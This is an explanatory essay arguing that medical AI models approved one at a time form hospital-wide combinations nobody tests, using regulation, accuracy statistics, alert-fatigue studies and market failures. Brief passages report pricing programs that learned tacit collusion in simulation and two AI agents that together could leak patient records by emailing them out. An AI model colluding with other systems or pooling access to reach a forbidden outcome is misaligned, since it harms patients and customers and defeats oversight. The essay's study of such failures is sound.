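# When individually approved models combine into an unvalidated whole

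## What approving a single medical model establishes

Medical AI models learn patterns from the records or scans of past patients and use those patterns to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether a scan shows a clot or how likely an infection is. Some newer models also write text. A regulator, or a hospital through its own review, approves each model separately for one stated purpose. A large hospital, though, may run dozens of approved models on the same patients. Those models, together with the staff, queues and records that link them, form a combined system, which usually has no approval of its own.

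Five software tools can act on one hospital patient in a single day. For example, a 71-year-old comes to the emergency department short of breath and has a chest CT. A triage device, which moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's reading queue, flags a possible pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). On the ward, a second tool recalculates the patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever a new blood pressure or lab result arrives, and pages the nurse if the risk crosses a threshold. A third does much the same for deterioration of any kind. When the doctor prescribes a blood thinner and an antibiotic, the ordering software warns that the two interact. During the ward round, a note-writing tool drafts the entry for the patient's record from the conversation.

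*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient in an ordinary setting. A sepsis algorithm has fired three times in one night shift for the patient, who looks well. Elsewhere, an AI scribe is drafting clinic notes, and a triage tool has just moved a chest CT to the top of the list. Suppose each tool performs exactly as it did when it was approved. Could the patient still come to a harm that none of the tools would have caused alone, and would anyone's test have found it beforehand? The answer depends on what each approval established, which is less than the word "approval" suggests.

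### What the test holds fixed

A review starts from the device's intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and setting for which the maker submits it and reviewers judge it. For the triage device, this might be flagging suspected pulmonary embolism on adults' chest CTs to help radiologists decide what to read next. The maker then chooses a comparator, which may be an earlier device or a reference standard, meaning the best available answer for each case, such as the agreed reading of three radiologists. The maker then runs the model on a test set of cases not used to train the model and counts how often it is right.

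The test set also comes from particular hospitals in particular years, so it reflects which patients got a scan, how quickly staff acted, and what other software was running. A test on stored scans has to treat these conditions as fixed, because a model that reads a 2022 scan in 2026 cannot affect the care given in 2022. A randomized trial is better in this respect because real staff respond to the model. But the two arms normally share a hospital and its other tools, so the trial measures what the model adds under those conditions, and the result might differ under others.

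The conditions in which a model is used can change while the model stays the same. *'Depth over breadth'*, a Becker's trade-press survey of large US health systems, reports that NYU Langone Health in New York dropped a COVID-19 risk tool that nurses used at shift handover. Clinicians thought well of the tool, but its output mattered less once COVID-19 had gone from the main reason for admission to one more condition that admitted patients happened to have.

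### Clearance, certification and local review

In the United States, most of these models reach the market by a route called 510(k). The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* lists what the comparison covers, including intended use, design, performance, safety, effectiveness and labelling. The maker must name the predicate most like its own device, and may sometimes add others. The comparison is therefore between similar products. The list does not include the other models a buyer already has, though separate rules address devices that makers intend for use together.

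The amount of clinical testing behind a clearance varies widely. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, 668 of them through 510(k). Fewer than half of the 691 had a reported sample size, and the median among those was 300. Only six had a randomized trial. In orthopaedics, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, the FDA cleared 22.8% of devices with no reported clinical testing, based on their similarity to a predicate device.

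The European Union has no predicate requirement. Makers of most diagnostic software apply to a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated. The certifier audits the maker's quality system and examines a technical file. The file includes a clinical evaluation, in which the maker uses data to argue that the device achieves its intended purpose at an acceptable risk. If the certifier is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product. The file again concerns one device and its stated purpose.

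Some software needs no device approval. US law excludes clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, scores or recommendations, from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them. The software must not analyse images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional independently check the basis of a recommendation. The agency lists notifications about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of software that can qualify. A tool for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify, because a clinician in a hurry cannot check its reasoning. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from a few routine facts, but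 the same tool remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The triage device used on the patient with the suspected clot needed clearance because it reads an image. The drug alerts probably did not. The sepsis and deterioration scores appear to be devices under the FDA's current interpretation, at least if they are meant to trigger immediate action. Note-writing tools have generally entered clinics without device review. So the five tools used on this patient did not all pass the same kind of test. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes the FDA's recent loosening of decision-support oversight as shifting responsibility onto developers and health systems, which makes the hospital's own review more important.

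That review usually includes local validation. Staff run the model on the hospital's past records, or in silent mode (on live data, without showing the output to clinicians), and compare its predictions with what happened. A pilot on a few wards may follow. At the Mayo Clinic, the review can cover performance, safety, workflow, privacy and security, according to ICT&health's *Inside Mayo Clinic’s 150 AI models* (2026). NYU Langone's review starts with the project's risk and then brings in technical, clinical, legal and compliance staff, as its head of applied AI explains in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026). Both reviews can consider workflow, which a test on stored scans cannot, but each still covers a single tool or project.

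Hospitals also vary in how thoroughly they evaluate their models. ASTP (2025), a federal health-technology office, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them had evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI and under half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. Those percentages are rough because the sample was just over two dozen leaders, according to *Validation and Trust* (2026) from UPMC, the health system whose own centre co-produced the survey.

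### What the accuracy figures mean

Reviewers at every stage rely on a few measures. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, matters more to a nurse responding to them. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false even though sensitivity and specificity both look good.

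Positive predictive value also depends on how many patients in the ward have sepsis. If the same model is used where only 20 patients in 1,000 have it, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model flags 16 sick patients and 98 others, and its positive predictive value drops to 14%.

All three figures depend on the threshold at which the score triggers an alert, but the area under the curve does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Abdelqader and colleagues note that an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed, found an area of 0.63.

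A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the area under the curve would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change, but the predicted risks would be half the observed rates. A clinic that treats everyone above 20% would then miss patients whose correct risk is between 20% and 40%. Abdelqader and colleagues say that studies frequently neglect calibration, though it matters at least as much as ranking.

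Each of these numbers describes one model's performance on one set of patients. A sensitivity of 80% means the alert fires for 80% of septic patients. The table does not show how many of those alerts a nurse reads after a day of alerts from other software.

### How much evidence stands behind cleared devices

The fullest recent count of the evidence is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They first searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for each device's name together with terms such as mortality and readmission. They then collected the trial registration numbers attached to the FDA's 510(k) pages and traced those registrations to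 published papers.

Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from enrolment. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had an evaluation on patient-centred outcomes. The reviewers counted an evaluation as patient-centred only if the trial's primary endpoint was death, a stroke or other major illness, readmission, quality of life or the ability to function. They did not count accuracy, or faster workflow with no link to clinical events. Twenty-eight of the 34 trials did not qualify because their primary endpoint was accuracy or some other surrogate. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three registered trials.

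These counts include only what public sources show. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed makers' internal studies and unregistered trials, and that they could not open every 510(k) summary in full. The second step could also miss a trial that began after clearance, though the PubMed search might still find its results. The count of 34 trials, however, seems slightly high, because their own breakdown classes four of them as retrospective. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it can't show whether AI products are worse than the rest. The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably above three, but it would have to be much higher to change the overall conclusion.

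In a broader literature review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) similarly found that prospective and external validation were uncommon among the 275 records they charted, and that only 13 records measured workflow or process, even though their screening had favoured papers that mentioned prospective evaluation, deployment, economic value or a synthesis of earlier studies.

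This weak evidence on single devices is a separate problem from the missing evidence on combinations. Even if each of the 1,357 devices had a large trial showing that patients lived longer, each trial would have measured one device against the background of care at its own sites. A hospital that bought twenty of them would still have no measurement of the twenty running together. The gap that Abulibdeh and colleagues found makes combinations harder to reason about, since the parts are poorly understood, but filling it would not answer the question about the patient with five tools.

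### How many tools run at once, and how they meet

Twenty is a modest number compared with what some health systems report. NYU Langone told Becker's that it had 120 models running in spring 2026 and 153 more in development. Advocate Health, a 69-hospital system, reported more than 100 AI uses at scale, including 15 FDA-cleared imaging algorithms that prioritize critical findings. Universal Health Services had over 50 applications, and UPMC in Pittsburgh had over 30.

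These figures are a poor basis for ranking hospitals. Advocate's chief digital officer told Becker's that there is no universal definition of an AI "use case", and the Mayo Clinic had 466 algorithms deployed or in development in that survey but roughly 150 models in ICT&health's account a few months later. The totals also include billing, scheduling and research. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, but only 138 were active, and Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) shows that the inventory covers benefits processing and internal operations as well as care. The number of models involved in any one patient's care must be much smaller than the total, and none of these sources gives it. Some executives still worry about the total. The chief information officer of Universal Health Services warned that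 too many disconnected projects can "create fragmentation, increase risk and dilute impact".

Models in one hospital can affect each other through attention, queues, recommendations, data and inputs. A nurse who has dismissed three sepsis alerts since midnight may pay less attention to a deterioration alert. When one model moves a scan with a suspected clot to the top of the reading list, other patients' scans move down. One tool may prompt for fluids while another warns against them for the same patient, or two may call for the same blood test. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, the case is recorded as a high-risk patient who stayed well, and a model later trained on that record will learn from a case that the alert altered. One model may also use another's output, as when a risk score draws on a note drafted by an AI scribe, or both may depend on the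 same faulty measurement.

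## The argument that approving the parts leaves the whole untested

When two models share a nurse, a queue or a record, a short calculation shows how far their joint effect departs from their separate ones. Call the tools A and B, and let Y be the number of deaths per 1,000 patients under each arrangement. The interaction is:

Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

Here Y(A) means deaths with A alone. The figures below are invented.

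| Tools in use | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| A only | 45 |
| B only | 44 |
| Both | 46 |

Alone, A prevents five deaths and B prevents six. If the benefits simply added up, a hospital with both would have 39 deaths. It has 46, so the interaction is 46 − 45 − 44 + 50 = +7, or seven more deaths than the separate results predict. (If Y counted survivors, the sign would flip.)

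Each tool would pass a trial against care that uses neither, and so would the pair, since 46 is fewer than 50. But a hospital that already has B loses two more patients per 1,000 by adding A, and a hospital that already has A loses one more by adding B.

Some positive interaction is normal, because two tools cannot save the same patient twice. If B would have saved every patient whom A saves, the pair has 44 deaths, the same as B alone, and the interaction is +5. Overlap cannot explain an interaction above +5, so at +7 one tool must be interfering with the other.

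The calculation requires all four numbers, but separate approvals supply at most three. Each tool's trial measures deaths with neither tool and with that tool alone, so neither trial measures deaths with both.

### Properties that combine and properties that do not

Computer scientists use the term composition for the question of whether a whole keeps a property that each of its parts has, perhaps in a weaker form. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member, has been proven to compose. A procedure meets the standard at level ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1. When someone runs two such procedures on the same records, the factors multiply, so the exponents add. Two procedures at 0.1 therefore have a combined level of 0.2,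 and ten have a combined level of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. Privacy weakens with each release, but by a known amount, so a hospital that plans ten releases can work out the worst case without testing the ten together.

Fairness has no such rule. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that fair classifiers can combine into an unfair system. They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. The gap between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them on a scale made for that task. Two people equally qualified for a job are at distance zero, so a fair advertiser must be equally likely to try to show each of them the job ad.

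In one of their examples, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for the only ad space on a web page. Two visitors, Anna and Beth, are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. The seller bids for Anna with probability 0.6 and for Beth with probability 0.2, which is fair for that task because Anna is much more likely to buy household goods. The seller wins when both advertisers bid, so the job ad appears only if the employer bids and the seller doesn't. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for Anna and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for Beth.

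Beth is twice as likely to see the job ad, but an auditor who checked either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of fair classifiers will be unfair in combination under every tie-breaking rule. They suggest picking the advertiser at random before either one assesses the visitor. With a coin toss, Anna and Beth each see the job ad with probability 0.25, but the page shows fewer ads overall.

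Classifiers for the same task can also be fair individually but unfair together. Suppose two colleges independently admit one student with probability 30% and another with probability 20%, and this 10-point gap matches the difference in their qualifications. The chance of at least one place is 51% for the stronger student and 36% for the weaker, a gap of 15 points. With twenty such colleges, both students are almost sure of a place and the gap shrinks to about one point. Unfair parts can also combine into a fair system, so testing only the parts cannot reliably show whether the whole is fair.

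*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome separately may reach it together if it needs something from both. For example, one agent might be able to read patient records and the other to send outside email, so that only together could they leak the records. Like the fairness theorem, this result proves that there is no general guarantee, but it does not show how often combinations fail. The table of deaths shows that the claim that a medical tool lowers deaths has no guarantee either, and we can only learn how many real pairs resemble that table by measuring.

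### The argument in medicine

Applied to hospitals, the argument has four premises:

1. Each approval assumes a fixed background of care.
2. Other models change that background.
3. The change can be large enough to matter to patients.
4. No one else tests the result.

If all four hold, a hospital could run nothing but approved models and still have no evidence about what they do together.

Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, made the main medical case for judging systems instead of products. They discuss an FDA example in which a maker retrains an alert for unstable patients so that it fires 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Staff might come to doubt and discount an alert that sounds so long before anything visibly goes wrong, even though its measured performance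 is better. Gerke and colleagues use "system" mostly to mean people and institutions, such as care teams and insurers, and mention other companies' algorithms only briefly.

Katrina Sanders, chief medical officer of the healthcare company Aspen Medical, argues in the company's essay *Governing the AI stack* (2026) that hospitals validate individual tools but not the "stack" they form, so one tool's error can enter the record and pass into referrals, reports and billing. The essay gives no measured case of harm from a stack. In *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, Beger, an executive at GE HealthCare, makes the related complaint that validation is done as if the world did not change. Beger takes the idea from *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, in which Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that deploying an AI system changes the conditions in which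 its designers trained and tested it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, technology and institutions, and dismisses safety claims about a component without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". That seems too strong. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, the outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while generating alerts on 18% of hospitalizations. Testing one component was enough to reveal this problem, and a model that misses so many cases would be a weak part of almost any combination.

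### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Regulators also approve medicines one at a time, and many older patients take several every day. Drug trials have background conditions too, including the other medicines participants were taking. No one could run a trial of every combination, and most combinations do no harm. So approving products individually can't be unreasonable in itself.

But medicine also has checks for combinations. Before approval, drug makers study which enzymes break a drug down and which enzymes it blocks. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that clears the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and taking both can raise simvastatin to levels that damage muscle. Once pharmacologists know which enzyme a drug blocks, they can predict trouble with other drugs that the enzyme clears, without a trial of each pair. Pharmacists and prescribing software then compare every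 new prescription with the patient's medication list.

For models, the nearest equivalents to the enzymes involved in drug interactions are the things they share, such as a nurse's attention, a reading queue or a field in the record. A hospital could list which tools use each of these to narrow the search for pairs that interact badly, much as enzymes do for drugs. The list would not show how large an effect to expect, because there is no standard laboratory test for how tools interact on a busy ward.

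The comparison with drugs is imperfect in other ways too. Two drugs interact inside a patient who takes both, whereas a triage tool can delay the scan of a patient it never flagged. Simvastatin remains the same molecule from year to year, but a software maker may update a model several times in a year. Gerke and colleagues point out that software's effects, unlike a drug's, depend heavily on staffing, training, culture and workflow, so a pair of tools that works well in one hospital may work badly in another. A patient's chart also lists their drugs but may not list the models used in their care.

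### How often two tools meet

Another objection is that most pairs of tools never interact. NYU Langone's 120 models make 7,140 pairs, but a program that screens diabetics' eyes in an outpatient clinic and one that predicts sepsis in intensive care may share no patients, clinicians or data, in which case neither affects the other.

This is largely right. It narrows the argument and makes the problem more manageable, since a hospital need only worry about tools that share something. But makers design many tools for the same emergencies, so several are likely to act on the sickest patients. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that three models run on every angiogram, an X-ray study of the heart's arteries, at the Montreal Heart Institute. Even these models may not affect one another if each only displays a separate measurement.

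Tools can also affect each other without acting on the same patient. One radiologist may read scans for two departments that use different software. One model may also change the records that another later relies on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes this effect in a simulation of intensive care, where models could impair "their own function and that of other models".

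### Whether clinicians absorb the difference

With most models, a doctor or nurse sees the output before it affects the patient. They can weigh two alerts against each other, ignore one that makes no sense, and notice when two recommendations conflict. Other checks may catch what they miss. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, which examines an AI tool for screening colon biopsies, argues that safeguards already built into care can make even a higher error rate clinically acceptable. If so, models might interfere with each other considerably without much effect on patients.

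How well clinicians do this is uncertain. Beger describes a randomized trial, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2026, of 44 physicians trained in AI literacy. When the AI's advice contained planted errors, the physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3%, although they were free to ignore the advice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, cites a meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models. Some estimates favoured the combination, but they were too imprecise to predict whether a new setting would benefit. Clinicians and models may also fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI, so the second reader helps least with the lesions for which help is most needed.

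The way people use a tool may cancel its benefit. In the early 2000s, US public health insurance encouraged computer-aided detection for mammograms. Gerke and colleagues cite a study in which physicians performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they worked with the software.

All of this evidence concerns one tool at a time. It shows that clinicians miss some errors, but not how many they miss when they must attend to five tools at once. Clinicians also can't weigh what they can't see. A doctor at the bedside may reject a bad recommendation, but will probably not know that a triage tool has pushed the patient's scan down the queue.

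### When tools help each other

Interaction can be beneficial as well as harmful. If the pair in the worked example had 35 deaths per 1,000 instead of 46, the interaction would be −4, and each tool would prevent more deaths when used with the other than when used alone. One tool might catch cases the other misses, or make a doubtful alert more convincing.

Falk (2025), in *Conductor Needed for Healthcare's Growing AI Orchestra*, gives the example of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates several specialized AI agents and diagnosed a set of difficult published cases more accurately than single models did. But its designers built the agents to work together and then measured the result, while a hospital that buys five products from five vendors has neither designed them as a system nor tested them as one. Falk proposes a supervising program that would collect the tools' answers, report where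 they disagree and keep an auditable record.

So the argument still holds even if a benefit is possible, though it sounds less alarming. The objection is that no one knows whether the interaction helps or harms, or by how much. A hospital that never measures it could just as easily switch off a useful pair of models as keep a harmful one.

### Whether hospitals already run the test

Hospitals might test the whole combination themselves, since it exists only there. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found that many sources recommend a shadow deployment, also called silent mode, before a tool goes live.

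Such a run can reveal that a new model does badly on the inputs that the older tools produce. But it leaves the new model's effect on the older tools unknown, because output that no one sees cannot distract a nurse, reorder a queue or change a treatment.

A pilot with visible output can cover the rest if someone measures the right things. In the worked example, a hospital that already had B and ran a randomized trial of A would compare 44 deaths with 46, which would supply the missing number. But it would need well over 100,000 patients in each arm to detect that difference reliably, so most pilots will have to use measures such as time to treatment instead. They would also have to record how patients fare under the older tools, which people reviewing one new product have little reason to do.

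In many hospitals it isn't clear who would organize a test of the combined models. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes executives who struggle to find out which AI systems their own hospital has and where they operate. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that when departments choose AI separately, no one sees the risks across the organization. The law leaves gaps too. Still, the main evidence that no one tests the combination is the absence of published tests, and some hospitals may have run private ones.

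Gerke and colleagues considered having regulators assess the whole system. In its full form, their system approach might mean that regulators approve a tool for one named hospital, with its particular staff and workflow, and review that approval as conditions change. They concluded that today's regulators lack the expertise, resources and political support to do this, and suggested smaller steps, such as trials in the settings where people will use the software.

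### Two failures outside medicine

Beger supports the argument with two cases from markets, where records are better than in hospitals. The question in each case is whether tests of the separate parts would have shown the failure.

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines transaction records for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The official report, which they quote, traces the fall to an automated program that a mutual fund company used to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", so heavier trading by anyone made it sell faster.

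The traders who usually buy from a seller and sell on within the day could not absorb the program's sales. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, but the program sold about 35,000 in about thirteen minutes. By the end, the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

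The selling program would probably have passed a test on recorded prices, because recorded prices do not fall when a program sells. But a careful reviewer could have found the fault by examining the program alone, since a rule that ignores price is dangerous wherever there may be too few buyers. Beger's description, in which every system carried out its objective correctly, leaves out this flaw.

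High-frequency traders, the fastest traders, are better evidence for the argument. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes did not differ statistically between the fall and the three previous days. A test on those earlier days would have found nothing unusual. Yet in an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash, but that their responses to the selling made it worse. Behaviour that had been harmless became damaging because of what the selling program was doing.

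The pricing case is clearer. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated markets in which programs chose prices and learned from the profits. In the basic version, two firms' programs each had 15 possible prices and stored both firms' last prices. Each program kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for every combination of those last prices and its own next price, estimating the long-run profit from that choice. After each round, the program adjusted one entry using the profit it had just earned. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the one with the highest estimate.

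Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit if both firms acted as a single monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs' profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they exchanged no messages. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high level.

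A test of one program would have missed this collusion. Against a rival with fixed prices, a program has no one to punish or reward, so a reviewer would see only a competent profit-maximizer. In the simulations, programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, came close to competitive prices, and so did very short-sighted ones. A test with a live rival could also have been misleading, because the collusion depended almost entirely on the particular pair of programs. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before climbing again as the programs adjusted.

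The algorithms did this in simulated markets, not in real ones as Beger writes, and learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. The mechanism may not carry over to hospitals, because it depends on programs that keep learning from each other. Every medical algorithm that the FDA had authorized when Gerke and colleagues wrote was "locked", meaning that it did not change with use. Locked tools cannot learn to collude, so their situation is closer to the Flash Crash, where programs with fixed rules ran into a limit on how much others could absorb. In a hospital, that limit might be a nurse's or radiologist's time.

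Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena pricing programs and run them together in a replica of the market under investigation. Their own simulations used a short equation to represent the customers. A replica of a hospital ward would also need to represent the nurses and doctors, whose reactions are much harder to specify.

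## Alerts that compete for one clinician's attention

Two models that share no data can still affect each other if the same nurse receives alerts from both. An alert usually arrives as a pop-up in the patient's record or a page to a phone, and the recipient has to stop, read it and decide what to do. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it without following its recommendation. Alert fatigue is a reduced response to alerts from receiving many of them, or many uninformative ones.

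Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In the first, cognitive overload, clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort, and the uninformative ones take effort away from the rest. In the second, desensitization, clinicians respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it, even if they receive few others.

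Overload and desensitization should have different effects on a ward that has a sepsis alert and adds a deterioration alert. If overload is the problem, nurses should respond less to the sepsis alert soon after the new tool arrives, especially if the new tool is often wrong, and their response should recover if the hospital switches the new tool off. If desensitization is the problem, the response to the new alert should start high and decline over months, whatever happens to the sepsis alert. Only overload is an interaction between tools, and a long enough trial of one tool could detect desensitization. The two may also overlap, because a nurse who sees many similar pop-ups might stop noticing pop-ups of any kind.

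Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some had become so used to alerts that they clicked through them automatically, and one compared it to whack-a-mole. Others were worn out by having to interpret each alert. Some had gone back to reading alerts carefully after making a mistake, but the old habit tended to return. Twenty interviews can't show how much habit and mental effort each contribute to alert fatigue.

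### How false alarms add up

Suppose a hospital runs ten alerting tools on patients who have none of the ten conditions. Each tool has a specificity of 95%, so it has a 5% chance of a false alarm for each patient. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of these patients get at least one. With twenty tools, it would be 64%.

False alarms from real tools are unlikely to be independent, because many of the tools use the same vital signs. A fast pulse caused by pain could trigger both a sepsis alert and a deterioration alert. If all ten tools gave false alarms for the same patients, only 5% of healthy patients would get any, but each of those would get ten. If the false alarms never overlapped, 50% would get one each.

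For an intermediate case, suppose that 10% of healthy patients have a fast pulse, and that each tool has a 32% chance of a false alarm on them and a 2% chance on other healthy patients. Each tool still has an overall specificity of 95%, but about 26% of healthy patients now get at least one false alarm. Correlation changes which patients get the false alarms, but in all of these cases staff have to deal with an average of 50 from the ten tools per 100 healthy patients.

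Some sepsis models also have a specificity below 95%. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a recent model in silent mode on 198,494 hospital visits. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity, it wrongly flagged 19.3% of visits without sepsis. Ten independent tools with that false-positive rate would give 88% of healthy patients at least one false alarm.

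Many tools also recalculate their scores throughout the day, so one patient can set off the same alert several times. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where a tool scores every patient six times a day. If 5% of those 120 scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day from that tool, and ten such tools would produce 60. The paper suggests agreeing with staff on a maximum number of alerts before training the model.

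### Reminders to 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations in a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The software generally showed reminders when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug warnings, although nurse practitioners accepted them more than four times as often as physicians.

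The researchers calculated the share of reminders each clinician accepted and looked for factors associated with a low rate. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), a relative drop such as from 20% to 14%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was also associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

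The data also allow a rough check on whether one kind of alert interferes with another. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 1.91 times as high for each additional drug warning they received per visit, although it should have been lower if the overload account were right. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines, explains this result. That's reasonable, but if unmeasured differences between patients can nearly double an acceptance rate, they might also account for some of the 30% drop.

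### What the 30% drop would mean if it were causal

Suppose each additional reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, however many there already are. With k reminders per visit, the acceptance rate is then proportional to 0.7^k and the number of accepted reminders to k × 0.7^k. That number peaks at k ≈ 2.8, so three reminders per visit yield the most acceptances. The table assumes a 40% acceptance rate for a single reminder, which puts the rate for three reminders close to the study's median.

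| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

When a clinic adds a fourth reminder, clinicians accept it at 14 visits in 100. But they accept 18 fewer reminders from the other three, so the total falls by four. A trial that counted only responses to the new reminder would record 14 useful actions and miss the drop in the others. With six reminders, clinicians would accept no more in total than they did with one.

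The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit, so on this reading many were already near the peak. However, the confidence interval for the peak runs from about two reminders to about five.

A comparison between clinicians can't establish that the extra reminders caused the drop, because nobody assigned the number of reminders at random. Clinicians who received more may have had patients with more problems and less time for each. The researchers adjusted for illness, but only with a count based on billing records. The causation could also run the other way, because clinicians who ignore reminders will see more of them if each one returns until someone acts on it. The researchers' adjustment for repeats may remove only part of this effect.

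Acceptance per alert is also a flawed measure because it can fall even when clinicians use an alert just as much for each patient. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that fired 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times afterwards. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per alert fell from about 60% to 14%.

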